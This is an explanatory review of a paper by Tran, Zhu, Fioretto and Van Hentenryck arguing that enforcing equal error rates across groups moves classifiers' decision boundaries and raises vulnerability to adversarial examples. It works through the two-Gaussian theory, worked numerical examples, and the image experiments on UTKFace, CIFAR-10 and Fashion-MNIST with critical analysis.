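# Ferdinando Fioretto and co-authors on how enforcing fairness increases adversarial vulnerability

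## The claim and the notions of fairness and robustness behind it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might assign a photograph to an age range or a loan application to "will repay" or "will default". Overall accuracy is only one way to judge a classifier. A lender's classifier that errs on 5% of all applicants may err on 3% of one ethnic group and 15% of another, which is a problem of fairness. Robustness is a separate concern, because an attacker can often change a neural network's answer by altering an image so slightly that a person would not notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

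In November 2022 the computer scientists Cuong Tran, Keyu Zhu, Ferdinando Fioretto and Pascal Van Hentenryck argued that training a classifier to make mistakes equally often in every group may make it easier to fool with small changes to its inputs. Their explanation involves the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes from one category to another. Equalising the error rates can move this boundary closer to the data. They proved this for a simple model with two bell-shaped groups of data and reported similar effects in image-recognition networks.

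### Two versions of the paper

The title of the 2022 preprint, *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, was an unqualified causal claim. Fioretto still used it in April 2024, when he announced on his home page that IJCAI, a large international AI conference, had accepted the paper. The paper appeared in the August proceedings under a milder title, *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024). The authors also changed the introduction. In 2022 they presented their result as the first of its kind, but in the published version they write only that few studies have examined fairness and robustness together.

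The published version softens the claim unevenly. In the introduction, Tran, Zhu and colleagues write that enforcing fairness "may negatively affect" robustness, but a few paragraphs later they write that it "comes at the expense of" robustness. Their conclusion repeats the old title almost word for word. The theorems are the same in both versions.

The authors also ask readers not to take the result as an argument against building fairer models, and call instead for research into acceptable trade-offs. That reading is right, because they do not establish how much robustness is worth giving up for equal error rates. The answer surely depends on whether anyone has a reason to attack the system.

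### Where it sits in Fioretto's work

Fioretto, now at the University of Virginia, has spent several years on the related question of which groups are worse off when engineers impose an extra requirement on a model. One such requirement is differential privacy, a method that adds calibrated noise so that a result reveals little about any one person in the data. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (Tran, Dinh and Fioretto, 2021) analyses why private training reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. The four researchers who wrote the vulnerability paper then surveyed the field in *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022), which describes how noise in census data can leave some school districts with systematically less money than the true counts would give them.

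Networks may also need to be small enough to fit on a cheap device, so engineers prune them by deleting their least important parameters. In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) pruned a network that classifies faces by ethnicity. Accuracy held steady or rose for the White group, which made up 42% of the data, but fell drastically for the group "Others", which made up 7%. They explained this partly by some groups' being closer to the decision boundary. The argument about adversarial attacks depends on the same distance.

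These earlier papers found that imposing other requirements reduced fairness, whereas the vulnerability paper finds that requiring fairness reduces robustness. In March 2024, Fioretto wrote for a general audience in The Conversation that attempts to ensure fairness can have unintended consequences, in an article titled *Building fairness into AI is crucial and hard to get right*.

### Equal error rates, and what they leave out

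"Fairness" in the paper means accuracy parity: the classifier gets the same share of every group wrong. The authors take the notion from Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, and state it with a tolerance. Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for its true label, $A$ for the person's group and $f_\theta$ for a classifier with parameters $\theta$. The error rate of group $a$ is $R_a=\Pr(f_\theta(X)\neq Y\mid A=a)$, and the error rate of the whole population is $R=\Pr(f_\theta(X)\neq Y)$. Accuracy parity then requires, for every group $a$,

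$$\left|R_a-R\right|\le\alpha .$$

The left-hand side is the group's fairness violation, and $\alpha$ is the largest violation the designer allows. The classifier does not receive $A$ as an input when it makes predictions, so it cannot simply apply a different rule to each group.

Group sizes affect each group's violation because the formula compares each group with the whole population. If two equally large groups have error rates of 4% and 12%, the population rate is 8% and both groups have a violation of 4 points. If the first group instead makes up 90% of the population, the population rate drops to 4.8%, and the violations become 0.8 points for the majority and 7.2 points for the minority.

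Two other notions are easy to confuse with this one. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions, so the bank approves the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires equal error rates across groups within each true label. Among people who would repay, the bank refuses the same share of each group, and among people who would default, it approves the same share of each group.

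Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay a loan. A perfect classifier approves exactly those people, so it satisfies accuracy parity and equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) draw this contrast in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*. A bound from Zhao and Gordon implies that any classifier that satisfies demographic parity here must err on at least 10% of one of the groups, which is half the difference in repayment rates. Accuracy parity requires a loss of accuracy only when errors are unavoidable and one group is harder to classify than another. Fioretto and co-authors' results concern only accuracy parity, and a classifier that satisfies one of the other two notions might behave differently under attack.

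### Training for equal error rates

Training algorithms rarely work on error rates directly, since a count of errors jumps by whole units and gives no hint of which way to adjust the parameters. They work on a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss $L_\theta(D)$ over the dataset $D$. For fair training, Tran and colleagues add a penalty, where $D_a$ is the part of the data that belongs to group $a$:

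$$\theta_f(\lambda)=\arg\min_\theta\; L_\theta(D)+\lambda\sum_{a}\left|L_\theta(D_a)-L_\theta(D)\right| .$$

The fairness penalty $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes a difference in loss between groups. When $\lambda$ is zero, the second term vanishes and training is ordinary. Suppose there are two equally large groups and two candidate models. One model has a loss of 0.2 on the first group and 0.6 on the second, for an average of 0.4. The other has a loss of 0.5 on both. The unequal model scores $0.4+0.4\lambda$ and the equal one 0.5, so training favors the equal model once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25. Choosing the equal model raises the first group's loss from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers the second's only from 0.6 to 0.5. The objective allows this because it rewards a smaller gap between groups, whether one group's loss rises or the other's falls.

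The penalty also compares losses, whereas accuracy parity compares error rates. Two groups can have the same average loss but different error rates, because a few confidently wrong answers may raise a group's average loss as much as many marginally wrong ones.

In an appendix the authors try a second method, which gives more weight to the worst-served groups. It minimises

$$\sum_{a}\frac{1}{q+1}\,L_\theta(D_a)^{q+1},\qquad q\ge 0 .$$

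The derivative of each term is $L_\theta(D_a)^q$ times the derivative of the group's loss, so each group is weighted by its current loss raised to the power $q$. With $q=0$, all groups have equal weight. With $q=1$, a group whose loss is 0.6 counts three times as much as one whose loss is 0.2, and with $q=2$ it counts nine times as much. The larger $q$ is, the closer training comes to minimising only the loss of the group with the highest loss.

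### Robust error and its two parts

An attacker may add a change $\tau$ to the input, provided that its size $\|\tau\|_p$ stays within a limit $\epsilon$, the perturbation size. The subscript $p$ fixes how to measure size. With $p=\infty$, a common choice for images, no single pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$; with $p=2$ the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. The robust error is the share of inputs for which some permitted change produces a wrong answer:

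$$L^{\mathrm{rob}}_\theta(\epsilon)=\Pr\left(\exists\,\tau,\ \|\tau\|_p\le\epsilon:\ f_\theta(X+\tau)\neq Y\right).$$

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split this quantity in two, and the fairness paper adopts the split:

$$L^{\mathrm{rob}}_\theta(\epsilon)=L^{\mathrm{nat}}_\theta+L^{\mathrm{bdy}}_\theta(\epsilon).$$

The natural error $L^{\mathrm{nat}}_\theta$ is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $L^{\mathrm{bdy}}_\theta(\epsilon)$ is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after some change no larger than $\epsilon$. The two add up exactly to the robust error because the attacker may leave an input unchanged, so every input that the classifier already gets wrong counts towards the robust error.

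An invented example with 100 inputs and three models shows why the split matters.

| Model | Wrong without any attack | Right, but an attack can flip it | Robust error | Right answers that an attack can flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 | 28 | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| B | 20 | 16 | 36 | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| C | 10 | 26 | 36 | 26 of 90 (29%) |

Models B and C have the same robust error, eight points above A's, but only C is easier to fool than A. An attacker can overturn one in five of B's correct answers, the same share as for A, and B's boundary error is slightly lower than A's. B's robust error is higher only because B is less accurate. Fair training often lowers accuracy, so a rise in robust error afterward is weak evidence that the model has become more vulnerable, while a rise in boundary error is much better evidence.

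Boundary error alone can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which the inputs are spread evenly along a line and the true labels alternate in stripes of width $\epsilon$. The best classifier on unaltered inputs makes no mistakes, but a shift of at most $\epsilon$ can move any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has a boundary error of zero but is wrong on half of the unaltered inputs.

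### Distance to the decision boundary

How easily an attacker can flip an answer depends on how far the input lies from the decision boundary. The paper defines this distance as the largest change that leaves the classifier's answer the same, whatever direction the change takes:

$$\Delta(X,f_\theta)=\max\ \epsilon\quad\text{such that}\quad f_\theta(X+\tau)=f_\theta(X)\ \text{ for all }\ \|\tau\|\le\epsilon .$$

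If a classifier compares a single number $X$ with a threshold $\theta$, an input's distance from the boundary is $|X-\theta|$. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that are close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push them across it.

Tran and colleagues mostly reason about the average distance to the decision boundary, which is a looser guide to vulnerability. Suppose half the inputs lie at distance 2 and half at distance 10, and the attacker can move an input by 1. Moving the far half to distance 5 cuts the average from 6 to 3.5 without exposing any more inputs to attack. A shorter average distance makes greater vulnerability plausible, but confirming it requires attacking the model.

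### Two faces under attack

Fioretto and co-authors give an example of the effect before presenting any theory. They use UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 face photographs with age and ethnicity labels, to train two networks to predict age ranges, one in the ordinary way and one with the fairness penalty. They then attack both networks with RFGSM, a method that takes a small random step and then one in the direction that raises the model's loss. They add that predicting gender, race or similar traits from a face is itself a flawed task that raises deep ethical concerns.

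One photograph shows a child in the age range 0–10. Without the attack, both networks classify it correctly. Under attack, the ordinary network's prediction stays the same, while the fair network's changes to 50–60. The other photograph shows a woman in the range 50–60. The ordinary network incorrectly predicts 30–40 with or without the attack. The fair network classifies her correctly without the attack but predicts 10–15 under attack.

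The authors describe the fair network as much more brittle, and on these two pictures it is, since the attack changes both of its answers and neither of the ordinary network's. Splitting the errors into natural and boundary errors gives a fuller account. The ordinary network makes one natural error and no boundary errors, while the fair network makes no natural errors and two boundary errors, so the robust error is one out of two for the ordinary network and two out of two for the fair one. The difference comes entirely from the child's picture. The woman's picture counts as an error for both networks, although without an attack only the fair network gets her age right.

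## Why equal error rates move the decision boundary

Tran and colleagues derive the effect from a model small enough to solve by hand. Each input is a single number $X$, and its label is $-1$ or $1$. The two labels are equally common, and they are also the protected groups, so equal error rates across groups means equal error rates across labels. Within each label the inputs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

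$$X\mid Y=-1\ \sim\ N(\mu_-,\,1),\qquad X\mid Y=1\ \sim\ N(\mu_+,\,K^2),\qquad \mu_-<\mu_+,\quad K>1 .$$

The first group has a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a larger standard deviation, $K$. The classifier labels every input above a threshold $\theta$ as $1$, and training only sets where $\theta$ falls between the two means.

### Three thresholds on one line

Write $D=\mu_+-\mu_-$ for the distance between the means. The natural classifier makes the fewest errors on unaltered inputs, and its threshold lies where the two bell curves have the same height:

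$$\theta^{*}=\mu_-+\frac{K\sqrt{D^2+2(K^2-1)\ln K}-D}{K^2-1}.$$

The fair classifier has equal error rates. That requires the threshold to be the same number of standard deviations from each mean, so $\theta-\mu_-=(\mu_+-\theta)/K$, which gives

$$\theta_f=\mu_-+\frac{D}{K+1}.$$

The robust classifier minimises robust error. An attacker can push members of the compact group up by $\epsilon$ and members of the spread-out group down by $\epsilon$, so the robust threshold is the natural threshold for two curves whose means have each moved $\epsilon$ towards the other:

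$$\theta_r^{(\epsilon)}=\mu_-+\epsilon+\frac{K\sqrt{(D-2\epsilon)^2+2(K^2-1)\ln K}-(D-2\epsilon)}{K^2-1}.$$

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, had used the same substitution in a similar model with many features. They proved that robust training lowers the compact class's error on unaltered inputs and raises the spread-out class's. Tran and colleagues add the fair threshold to the comparison. Their Theorem 6.1 (Theorem 1 in the IJCAI version) gives the order

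$$\mu_-+\epsilon\ \le\ \theta_f\ \le\ \theta^{*}\ \le\ \theta_r^{(\epsilon)}\ \le\ \mu_+-\epsilon ,$$

provided that $\epsilon\le D/2$ and that $K$ does not exceed

$$B_K=\min\left\{\exp\left(\frac{(D-2\epsilon)^2}{2}\right),\ \frac{D}{\epsilon}-1\right\}.$$

Fairness moves the boundary from the natural threshold towards the compact group's mean, and robustness moves it the other way. The fair classifier therefore has the highest robust error, followed by the natural classifier and then the robust one. Boundary error has the same order if $\epsilon\le D/4$ and $K$ meets a slightly different bound.

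### A worked example

The theorems give the direction of each effect but not its size. Tran and colleagues illustrate the model with means of $-1$ and $1$ and $K=5$. If we add an attack of size $\epsilon=0.1$, their formulas give a fair threshold of $-0.667$, a natural threshold of $0.795$ and a robust threshold of $0.894$. The error rates below also follow from the model, but the paper does not report them.

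| Group and classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, natural classifier | 3.6% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Compact, fair classifier | 36.9% | 3.8% | 40.8% |
| Spread-out, natural classifier | 48.4% | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Spread-out, fair classifier | 36.9% | 0.8% | 37.7% |
| Everyone, natural classifier | 26.0% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Everyone, fair classifier | 36.9% | 2.3% | 39.2% |

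Switching to the fair classifier raises robust error by 12.4 percentage points. Natural error accounts for 10.9 of those points, so about 88% of the increase is accuracy lost even without an attack. Under a stronger attack with $\epsilon=0.3$, which is outside the theorem's range for $K=5$, lost accuracy would still make up 72% of the increase. The corollary on robust error therefore only weakly supports the paper's title.

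The corollary on boundary error is better support. An attacker can flip 1.1% of the natural classifier's correct answers and 3.6% of the fair classifier's. The compact group's bell curve is nearly five times as high at the fair threshold as at the natural one, so a small perturbation can push many more of its members across the fair threshold. The spread-out group's curve is so flat that its height is almost the same at both thresholds.

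All of the added boundary error therefore falls on the compact group, which the natural classifier served far better. The spread-out group's boundary error drops slightly, and its robust error falls by more than 11 points. Under attack, the gap between the two groups' error rates shrinks from about 45 points to 3. In this example, fairness makes the population as a whole more vulnerable, but the group it was meant to help becomes safer.

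Fairness also moves the threshold much further than robustness does, by 1.46 compared with 0.10. Using the robust threshold instead of the natural one lowers robust error by less than 0.05 percentage points.

### Equal error rates put the threshold at the median

Tran and colleagues explain the result by the average distance to the decision boundary, which is largest for the robust classifier and smallest for the fair one (Theorem 6.4; Theorem 2 at IJCAI). The fair threshold has the smallest average distance of all thresholds between the two means.

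The authors prove this with calculus, but a simpler argument also works. Suppose both groups have an error rate of 30%. Then 70% of the compact group and 30% of the spread-out group lie below the threshold. Because the groups are equally large, exactly half of all inputs lie below it. The same holds for any other shared error rate, so the fair threshold is the median of the pooled data.

The median is also the point with the smallest average distance to the inputs. Moving a threshold slightly to the right takes it further from every input on its left and closer, by the same amount, to every input on its right. The move shortens the average distance if more inputs lie on the right and lengthens it if more lie on the left, so the average is lowest when both sides have the same number of inputs.

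This argument holds for any two equally large groups that match the labels and share one threshold, whether or not their distributions are bell curves and whatever the value of $K$. The theorem is therefore more general than its authors claim, but it is also less informative about attacks, because the average includes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. A misclassified input far from the boundary raises the average, although nobody needs to attack it.

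In the worked example, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary falls from 2.91 under the natural classifier to 2.53 under the fair one. Among correctly classified inputs, it rises from 2.64 to 2.80, but the fair classifier is still easier to fool because more of the inputs it classifies correctly lie very close to the boundary.

### How strongly to penalise unfairness

The fair classifier above has exactly equal error rates. Theorem 6.5 (Theorem 3 at IJCAI) covers weaker requirements, using the fairness penalty $\lambda$. For $\lambda$ between zero and $(K-1)/(K+1)$, the threshold is

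$$\theta_f(\lambda)=\mu_-+\frac{K\sqrt{D^2+2(K^2-1)\ln\frac{K(1-\lambda)}{1+\lambda}}-D}{K^2-1}.$$

As long as the spread-out group has the higher error rate, the penalty gives its errors a weight of $1+\lambda$ and the compact group's errors a weight of $1-\lambda$. This has the same effect as treating the spread-out group as larger than it is. Once the error rates are equal, moving the boundary further would give the compact group the higher error rate, and the penalty would then weight that group's errors more heavily. Raising $\lambda$ above $(K-1)/(K+1)$ therefore has no further effect on the boundary.

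With $K=5$ the limit is $2/3$. The threshold is $0.795$ for $\lambda=0$, $0.360$ for $\lambda=1/3$, $0.029$ for $\lambda=1/2$ and $-0.667$ from $\lambda=2/3$ onward. The first half of the penalty range produces only 30% of the movement, so a mild penalty reduces the distance relatively little in this model, whereas Tran and colleagues write that the loss of distance is proportional to the strength of the fairness constraint.

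The paper does not explain a factor of two in the limit. The proof uses half the gap between the groups' error rates, whereas the penalty in the training objective equals the whole gap when there are two equal groups. With that penalty, the limit for $K=5$ would be $1/3$, but the result would have the same form.

### Which assumptions matter

Tran and colleagues call their assumptions "non-restrictive" but do not test each one individually. The calculations and counterexamples below use their definitions but are this report's own unless a source is named.

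In most applications, a protected group contains both positives and negatives, such as people who would repay a loan and people who would not. The median argument then fails, and fairness can make a classifier more robust. Take two groups of ten inputs, each with five negatives and five positives. In group A, four negatives are at 0, one is at 6, and all the positives are at 5. In group B, all the negatives are at 0, one positive is at 0.1, and the other four are at 5. The natural threshold lies between 0 and 0.1, where it makes one error in group A and none in group B. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.2 can flip ten of the nineteen correct answers. A threshold at 2.5 is fair because it makes one error in each group, and the same attacker cannot flip any correct answers, so robust error falls from 55% to 10%.

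The example is contrived, but it shows that equal error rates do not always reduce robustness. The effect depends on where the data are sparse.

**Equal group sizes.** According to one sentence in the published text, the analysis places no restriction on group sizes but focuses on balanced data. The formulas assume balance. Changing the group sizes moves the natural threshold but not the fair one. In the worked example, the two coincide when the spread-out group makes up five-sixths of the population. If its share is larger, fairness moves the boundary away from the compact group's mean. At 90%, the best natural threshold between the means is at $-1$, and the boundary error is about 1.06% for both classifiers.

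Unequal group sizes can also create the conflict, even when the groups are equally spread out. If $K=1$ and the groups are equally large, all three thresholds lie halfway between the means, so enforcing fairness does not increase error. If the group centred on $-1$ instead makes up 80% of the population, the natural threshold moves to 0.69, in favor of the majority, while the fair threshold stays at 0. Switching to the fair threshold then raises boundary error from 1.6% to 2.5% for $\epsilon=0.1$.

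Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) prove a related result in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* for normal distributions with equal spreads and any number of features. When one class is larger, the most robust linear classifier has a wider accuracy gap between the classes than the most accurate linear classifier. They start from robustness rather than fairness, but their result is consistent with the two pulling in opposite directions.

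Hu and colleagues also replace the normal distribution with the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often. If the class means are far enough apart, robust training then reduces the accuracy gap, so fairness and robustness improve together. They suspect that real images can resemble heavy-tailed data, because their accuracy results for strongly unequal classes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, looked more like the Cauchy theory than the normal one.

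When two normal distributions have different spreads, their curves cross twice, so the most accurate rule has two thresholds. In the worked example, that rule assigns an input to the compact group if it lies between $-2.96$ and $0.79$, and to the spread-out group otherwise. Tran and colleagues call their natural model the Bayes classifier, which means the most accurate classifier possible, but their model is only the most accurate of those with a single threshold.

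Adding a second threshold lowers the natural error from 26.0% to 16.5% and narrows the gap between the groups' error rates from 45 points to 21. The best rule with equal error rates now errs on 19.0% of each group, so fairness reduces accuracy by 2.5 points instead of 10.9. Fairness still raises boundary error, from 1.4% to 2.5%, so the direction of the paper's result holds. But the fair rule with two thresholds has a robust error of 21.6%, lower than the 26.8% of the natural classifier with one. Much of the harm that fairness appears to do in the model therefore comes from using too simple a classifier.

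The first part of the bound $B_K$ on $K$ ensures that the robust classifier still gets at least half of the spread-out group right under attack. For means of $-1$ and $1$, this part is at most $e^2$, about 7.4, and with $\epsilon=0.1$ it is 5.05, so the worked example only just qualifies. The paper's illustration includes a second case with $K=10$, which exceeds the bound for every $\epsilon$. The formula then puts the natural threshold at 1.15, above the spread-out group's mean and outside the range that the classifier may use. This matters little, because moving from the best permitted natural threshold, 1, to the fair one, $-0.82$, still raises boundary error from 0.5% to 2.2%.

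The model has one feature. The published paper states that an appendix extends it to more dimensions, and refers readers to the preprint for the appendices. The appendices of the 2022 preprint contain no such extension, and the outline embedded in the published PDF lists none.

The gap is easy to fill for the model of Xu and colleagues, in which all features are equally informative. The natural and robust classifiers both add up the features with equal weights and differ only in their thresholds. The best fair linear classifier uses the same weights, because the equal error rate is lowest along the line that joins the two means. The problem therefore reduces to one dimension, and the thresholds fall in the same order as in the one-dimensional proof. When features differ in how informative or how easy to attack they are, robust training may also change the weights, which the proof does not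 cover.

### A classifier that nobody can fool

The choice of fairness notion matters even more than these assumptions. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies demographic parity, since both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, and no attack can change its output. But in the two-group model it violates accuracy parity as badly as possible, because it is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other.

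Such a classifier is useless, with a robust error of 50% compared with 39% for the fair classifier in the worked example. But it shows that enforcing demographic parity may produce a model that is *harder* to fool, because one way to treat groups alike is to respond less to the input. Demographic parity does not guarantee this. In the same example, a threshold of $-1.5$ also gives both groups the same rate of positive answers and errs on half of all inputs, but its boundary error is 2.1%.

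## What the image experiments measured

The theorems cover classifiers that apply a single threshold to a single number. Image classifiers have decision boundaries too complicated to write down, so Tran and colleagues looked for the same effect by experiment. They trained neural networks with increasingly strong fairness enforcement, attacked them and compared their errors.

### Datasets, networks and attacks

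Two of the tasks use 48-by-48-pixel photographs from the UTKFace collection. In one, the networks sort them into five ethnic classes (White, Black, Indian, Asian and Others), and in the other, into nine age bins, from under 10 to over 59. The classes in both tasks differ in size. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 6,000 small photographs each, and Fashion-MNIST has ten equally large classes of greyscale clothing images.

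The smallest network has three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by three fully connected layers. The other two, ResNet-50 and VGG-13, are standard large designs. ResNet-50 has over 23 million parameters, and VGG-13 has 138 million by the authors' count. VGG-13 could not process Fashion-MNIST because the images have too few pixels for some of the network's filters.

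The fairness penalty $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 2, as does the exponent $q$ in the group-loss method. The authors stop at 2 because they expect larger values to reduce accuracy too much for practical use. Each result is an average over ten runs with different random starting parameters.

Most of the attacks use RFGSM, the two-step method from the example with two faces, and limit the change to each pixel value. The appendix adds tests with PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes many small steps and returns to the nearest permitted image whenever the total change exceeds the limit. In these tests, the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change. Either attack can miss a change that would have worked, so the measured boundary error is a lower bound on the true one.

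The main text and the appendix differ on how the authors trained some of the networks. The table gives the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) and the number of epochs (passes through the data).

| Dataset | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 0.001, 70 epochs | 0.001, 70 epochs |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1, 200 epochs | 0.01, 200 epochs |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1, 200 epochs | 0.01, 50 epochs |

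A tenfold difference in learning rate can change a network's accuracy and confidence. The face results, which make up most of the evidence in the main text, do not have this problem. In the 2022 version, Fioretto and his co-authors promised to release the code once the paper was accepted, but the published version contains no link to it.

### Results as the fairness penalty rises

With the small network, raising $\lambda$ lowered the fairness violation and raised the natural error on both face tasks and on CIFAR-10. It also sharply reduced the softmax gap, the difference between the network's two highest class probabilities. ResNet-50 and VGG-13 followed the same pattern, although Fioretto and co-authors report only that natural error "generally" rose. They use the softmax gap as a stand-in for distance to the decision boundary, so they read its fall as confirming their theory.

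They then measured boundary error directly by attacking VGG-13 on the ethnicity task, with $\lambda$ at 0, 1 and 2 and several perturbation sizes. The fair networks had higher natural errors and higher boundary errors, the latter "up to 9% larger" than those of the ordinary network. (The heading above this result reads "Boundary errors increase as fairness decreases", which is the reverse of the finding. Presumably the authors meant fairness violations.)

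The 9% could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If the ordinary network had a boundary error of 20%, the first would bring it to 21.8% and the second to 29%. The 2022 version introduced the figure as a "relative increase", which favors the smaller reading, but the IJCAI version dropped that phrase without specifying a unit. It is safer to assume a relative increase, which would make the effect modest even at its largest. The text gives no standard deviations, so it is hard to judge how much of such a difference could come from variation between runs.

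However, the fair networks gave fewer correct answers for an attacker to flip. If natural error rose from 20% to 25% while boundary error rose from 20% to 21.8%, the share of correct answers that an attacker could flip would rise from 25% to 29%.

The group-loss method, which gives more weight to groups with high losses, produced similar trends. In VGG-13 on the face tasks, raising $q$ lowered the fairness violation and the softmax gap and tended to raise natural error. But small values of $q$ reduced natural error on the age task, perhaps because the reweighting kept the network from overfitting. When the authors attacked ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and UTKFace, large enough values of $q$ typically lowered the fairness violation but raised both natural and boundary errors.

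Tran and colleagues treat $q=0$ as ordinary training, which is correct for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST because all their classes are the same size. On UTKFace, however, the formula with $q=0$ already gives each ethnic group equal weight, however few photographs it has, so the baseline for $q$ is a partly rebalanced network. The UTKFace results for $q$ and $\lambda$ therefore have different baselines.

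Fioretto and his co-authors report the same trends on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where all the classes are equally large, so unequal group sizes can't explain those results. The two-group model had shown that unequal sizes can create a conflict between fairness and robustness by themselves.

The paper does not compare fair and ordinary networks with the same natural error. The fair networks are generally less accurate, and a network made less accurate another way, such as by training on fewer images, might be just as easy to fool. So the experiments support the claim that this kind of fair training raises vulnerability, but they cannot show that equal error rates across groups are the reason.

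### Confidence is a poor measure of distance

A network first computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If there are two classes and their scores for an image differ by 4, the probabilities are 98.2% and 1.8%, so the softmax gap is 0.96. Dividing all of the network's scores by 4 changes the probabilities to 73.1% and 26.9% and reduces the gap to 0.46. But each image's higher-scoring class stays the same, so the boundary does not move and the same perturbations would flip the answer.

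Reducing confidence in this way can directly improve the fair-training objective. With two equally large groups, raising the better-served group's loss by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the average loss and subtracts $0.1\lambda$ from the penalty, so the objective improves once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/2. (The same holds for any number of equally large groups, in some cases from a smaller $\lambda$ onward.) Making correct answers less confident is an easy way to raise that loss. In the example above, it raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.31 without changing any answers. One would therefore expect the softmax gap to fall as $\lambda$ rises even if the boundary stayed where it was.

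The gap also fell under the group-loss method, which never rewards a higher loss in any group, so the penalty's effect on confidence is probably not the whole explanation. However, giving less weight to the easy groups may also make the network less confident about them.

The sources Fioretto and co-authors cite for the softmax gap offer limited support. Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, use the difference between the two highest raw scores, before the softmax, and write that it has only an "indirect link" to distance in the input space. They explain that the gap can grow without the distance growing, because a network can lower its loss either by moving the boundary away from the data or by making its probabilities change more steeply at the boundary. In their experiments, networks with an ordinary softmax tended to do the latter.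 To compare different models, they introduce a separate measure that does not depend on the scale of the scores.

The 2022 version also cited *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018), which does derive a guarantee from class scores. Its networks contain a layer that adds random noise, calibrated so that a small change to the input can shift the average scores by at most a known amount. In one simple setting, the top class is safe from attack if its average score is more than 2.7 times the runner-up's. An ordinary ResNet or VGG network has no such layer, so a large gap between its class scores does not guarantee robustness.

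Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) found more favorable evidence in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. They estimated the distance to the boundary for 10,000 test images by searching for the smallest change that flipped each answer, and compared it with the gap between the two highest raw scores. The rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 in 30 of 32 models, but only 0.28 and 0.43 in the other two. A correlation of 0.75 means the two measures put about seven out of eight pairs of images in the same order.

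But these were all adversarially trained models, unlike most of the networks in the fairness experiments. The correlation also reflects how images rank by distance to the boundary within a single model, whereas Tran and colleagues compare average gaps between models. Dividing all the scores by 4 would shrink the average gap without changing the rank correlation. Ngnawé and colleagues' method for estimating distances would have suited the fairness experiments better, since it does not depend on confidence.

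The measured boundary errors largely resolve this objection, because an attack that changes the network's answer shows that the boundary was within reach, however confident the network was. They are much stronger evidence than the softmax gap. They also support the proposed mechanism, since a higher boundary error means that more correctly classified images lie close to the boundary. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) nevertheless cites the paper for the weaker result, that fairness interventions can reduce the average distance to the boundary.

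Confidence could still distort the attacks. RFGSM follows the slope of the loss, and for a very confident network this slope can be so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero. The attack then fails even if the boundary is nearby, which would make the more confident, ordinary network look more robust than it is. Wang and Loog describe two standard checks for misleading slopes, attacks with more steps and attacks that do not use the target network's slopes. The PGD results in the appendix, where the authors report the same trends, provide only the first check.

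### Adversarial training with a fairness penalty

In a further experiment on the ethnicity task, Tran and colleagues tried to make one network both fair and robust. The published objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L_\theta(D)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\tau\|_\infty\le\epsilon_*}\ell\big(f_\theta(X_i+\tau),Y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_a\left|L_\theta(D_a)-L_\theta(D)\right| .$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is adversarial training. For each image, PGD searches for the permitted change that raises the loss $\ell$ the most, and the network then learns to classify the altered image correctly. The training perturbation size $\epsilon_*$ limits these changes, so it sets the strength of the attacks the network is trained against. It is separate from $\epsilon$, the size of the attack in the later test. The third term is the fairness penalty described earlier. The 2022 version omits the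 first term from the objective, which would put less weight on unaltered images, and the published version does not explain the difference.

A larger $\epsilon_*$ lowered the robust error at every value of $\lambda$, so adversarial training still works when the network must also be fair. However, a larger $\epsilon_*$ also raised the natural error significantly. A larger $\lambda$ lowered the fairness violation.

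There is less evidence here that fairness hurts robustness. The 2022 version plots the softmax gap for this experiment and reports that it shrinks as $\lambda$ rises. The IJCAI version omits that plot, and its text does not describe how $\lambda$ affects robust error when $\epsilon_*$ stays the same.

Fioretto and co-authors also suggest that combining fairness and robustness as Xu and colleagues proposed may do little to ease the conflict, but they tested a different combination. Xu and colleagues' method has two fairness components, one for accuracy on unaltered images and one for accuracy under attack. The penalty above compares only losses on unaltered images, so it has no direct effect on a group whose images are unusually easy to attack.

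### Who becomes more vulnerable

Only one comparison in the paper breaks distances down by group. It gives the small network's accuracy and average softmax gap for each ethnic group, with $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$. The fair network has smaller differences in accuracy between groups and a smaller overall average gap. The paper does not report attack errors by group for any dataset.

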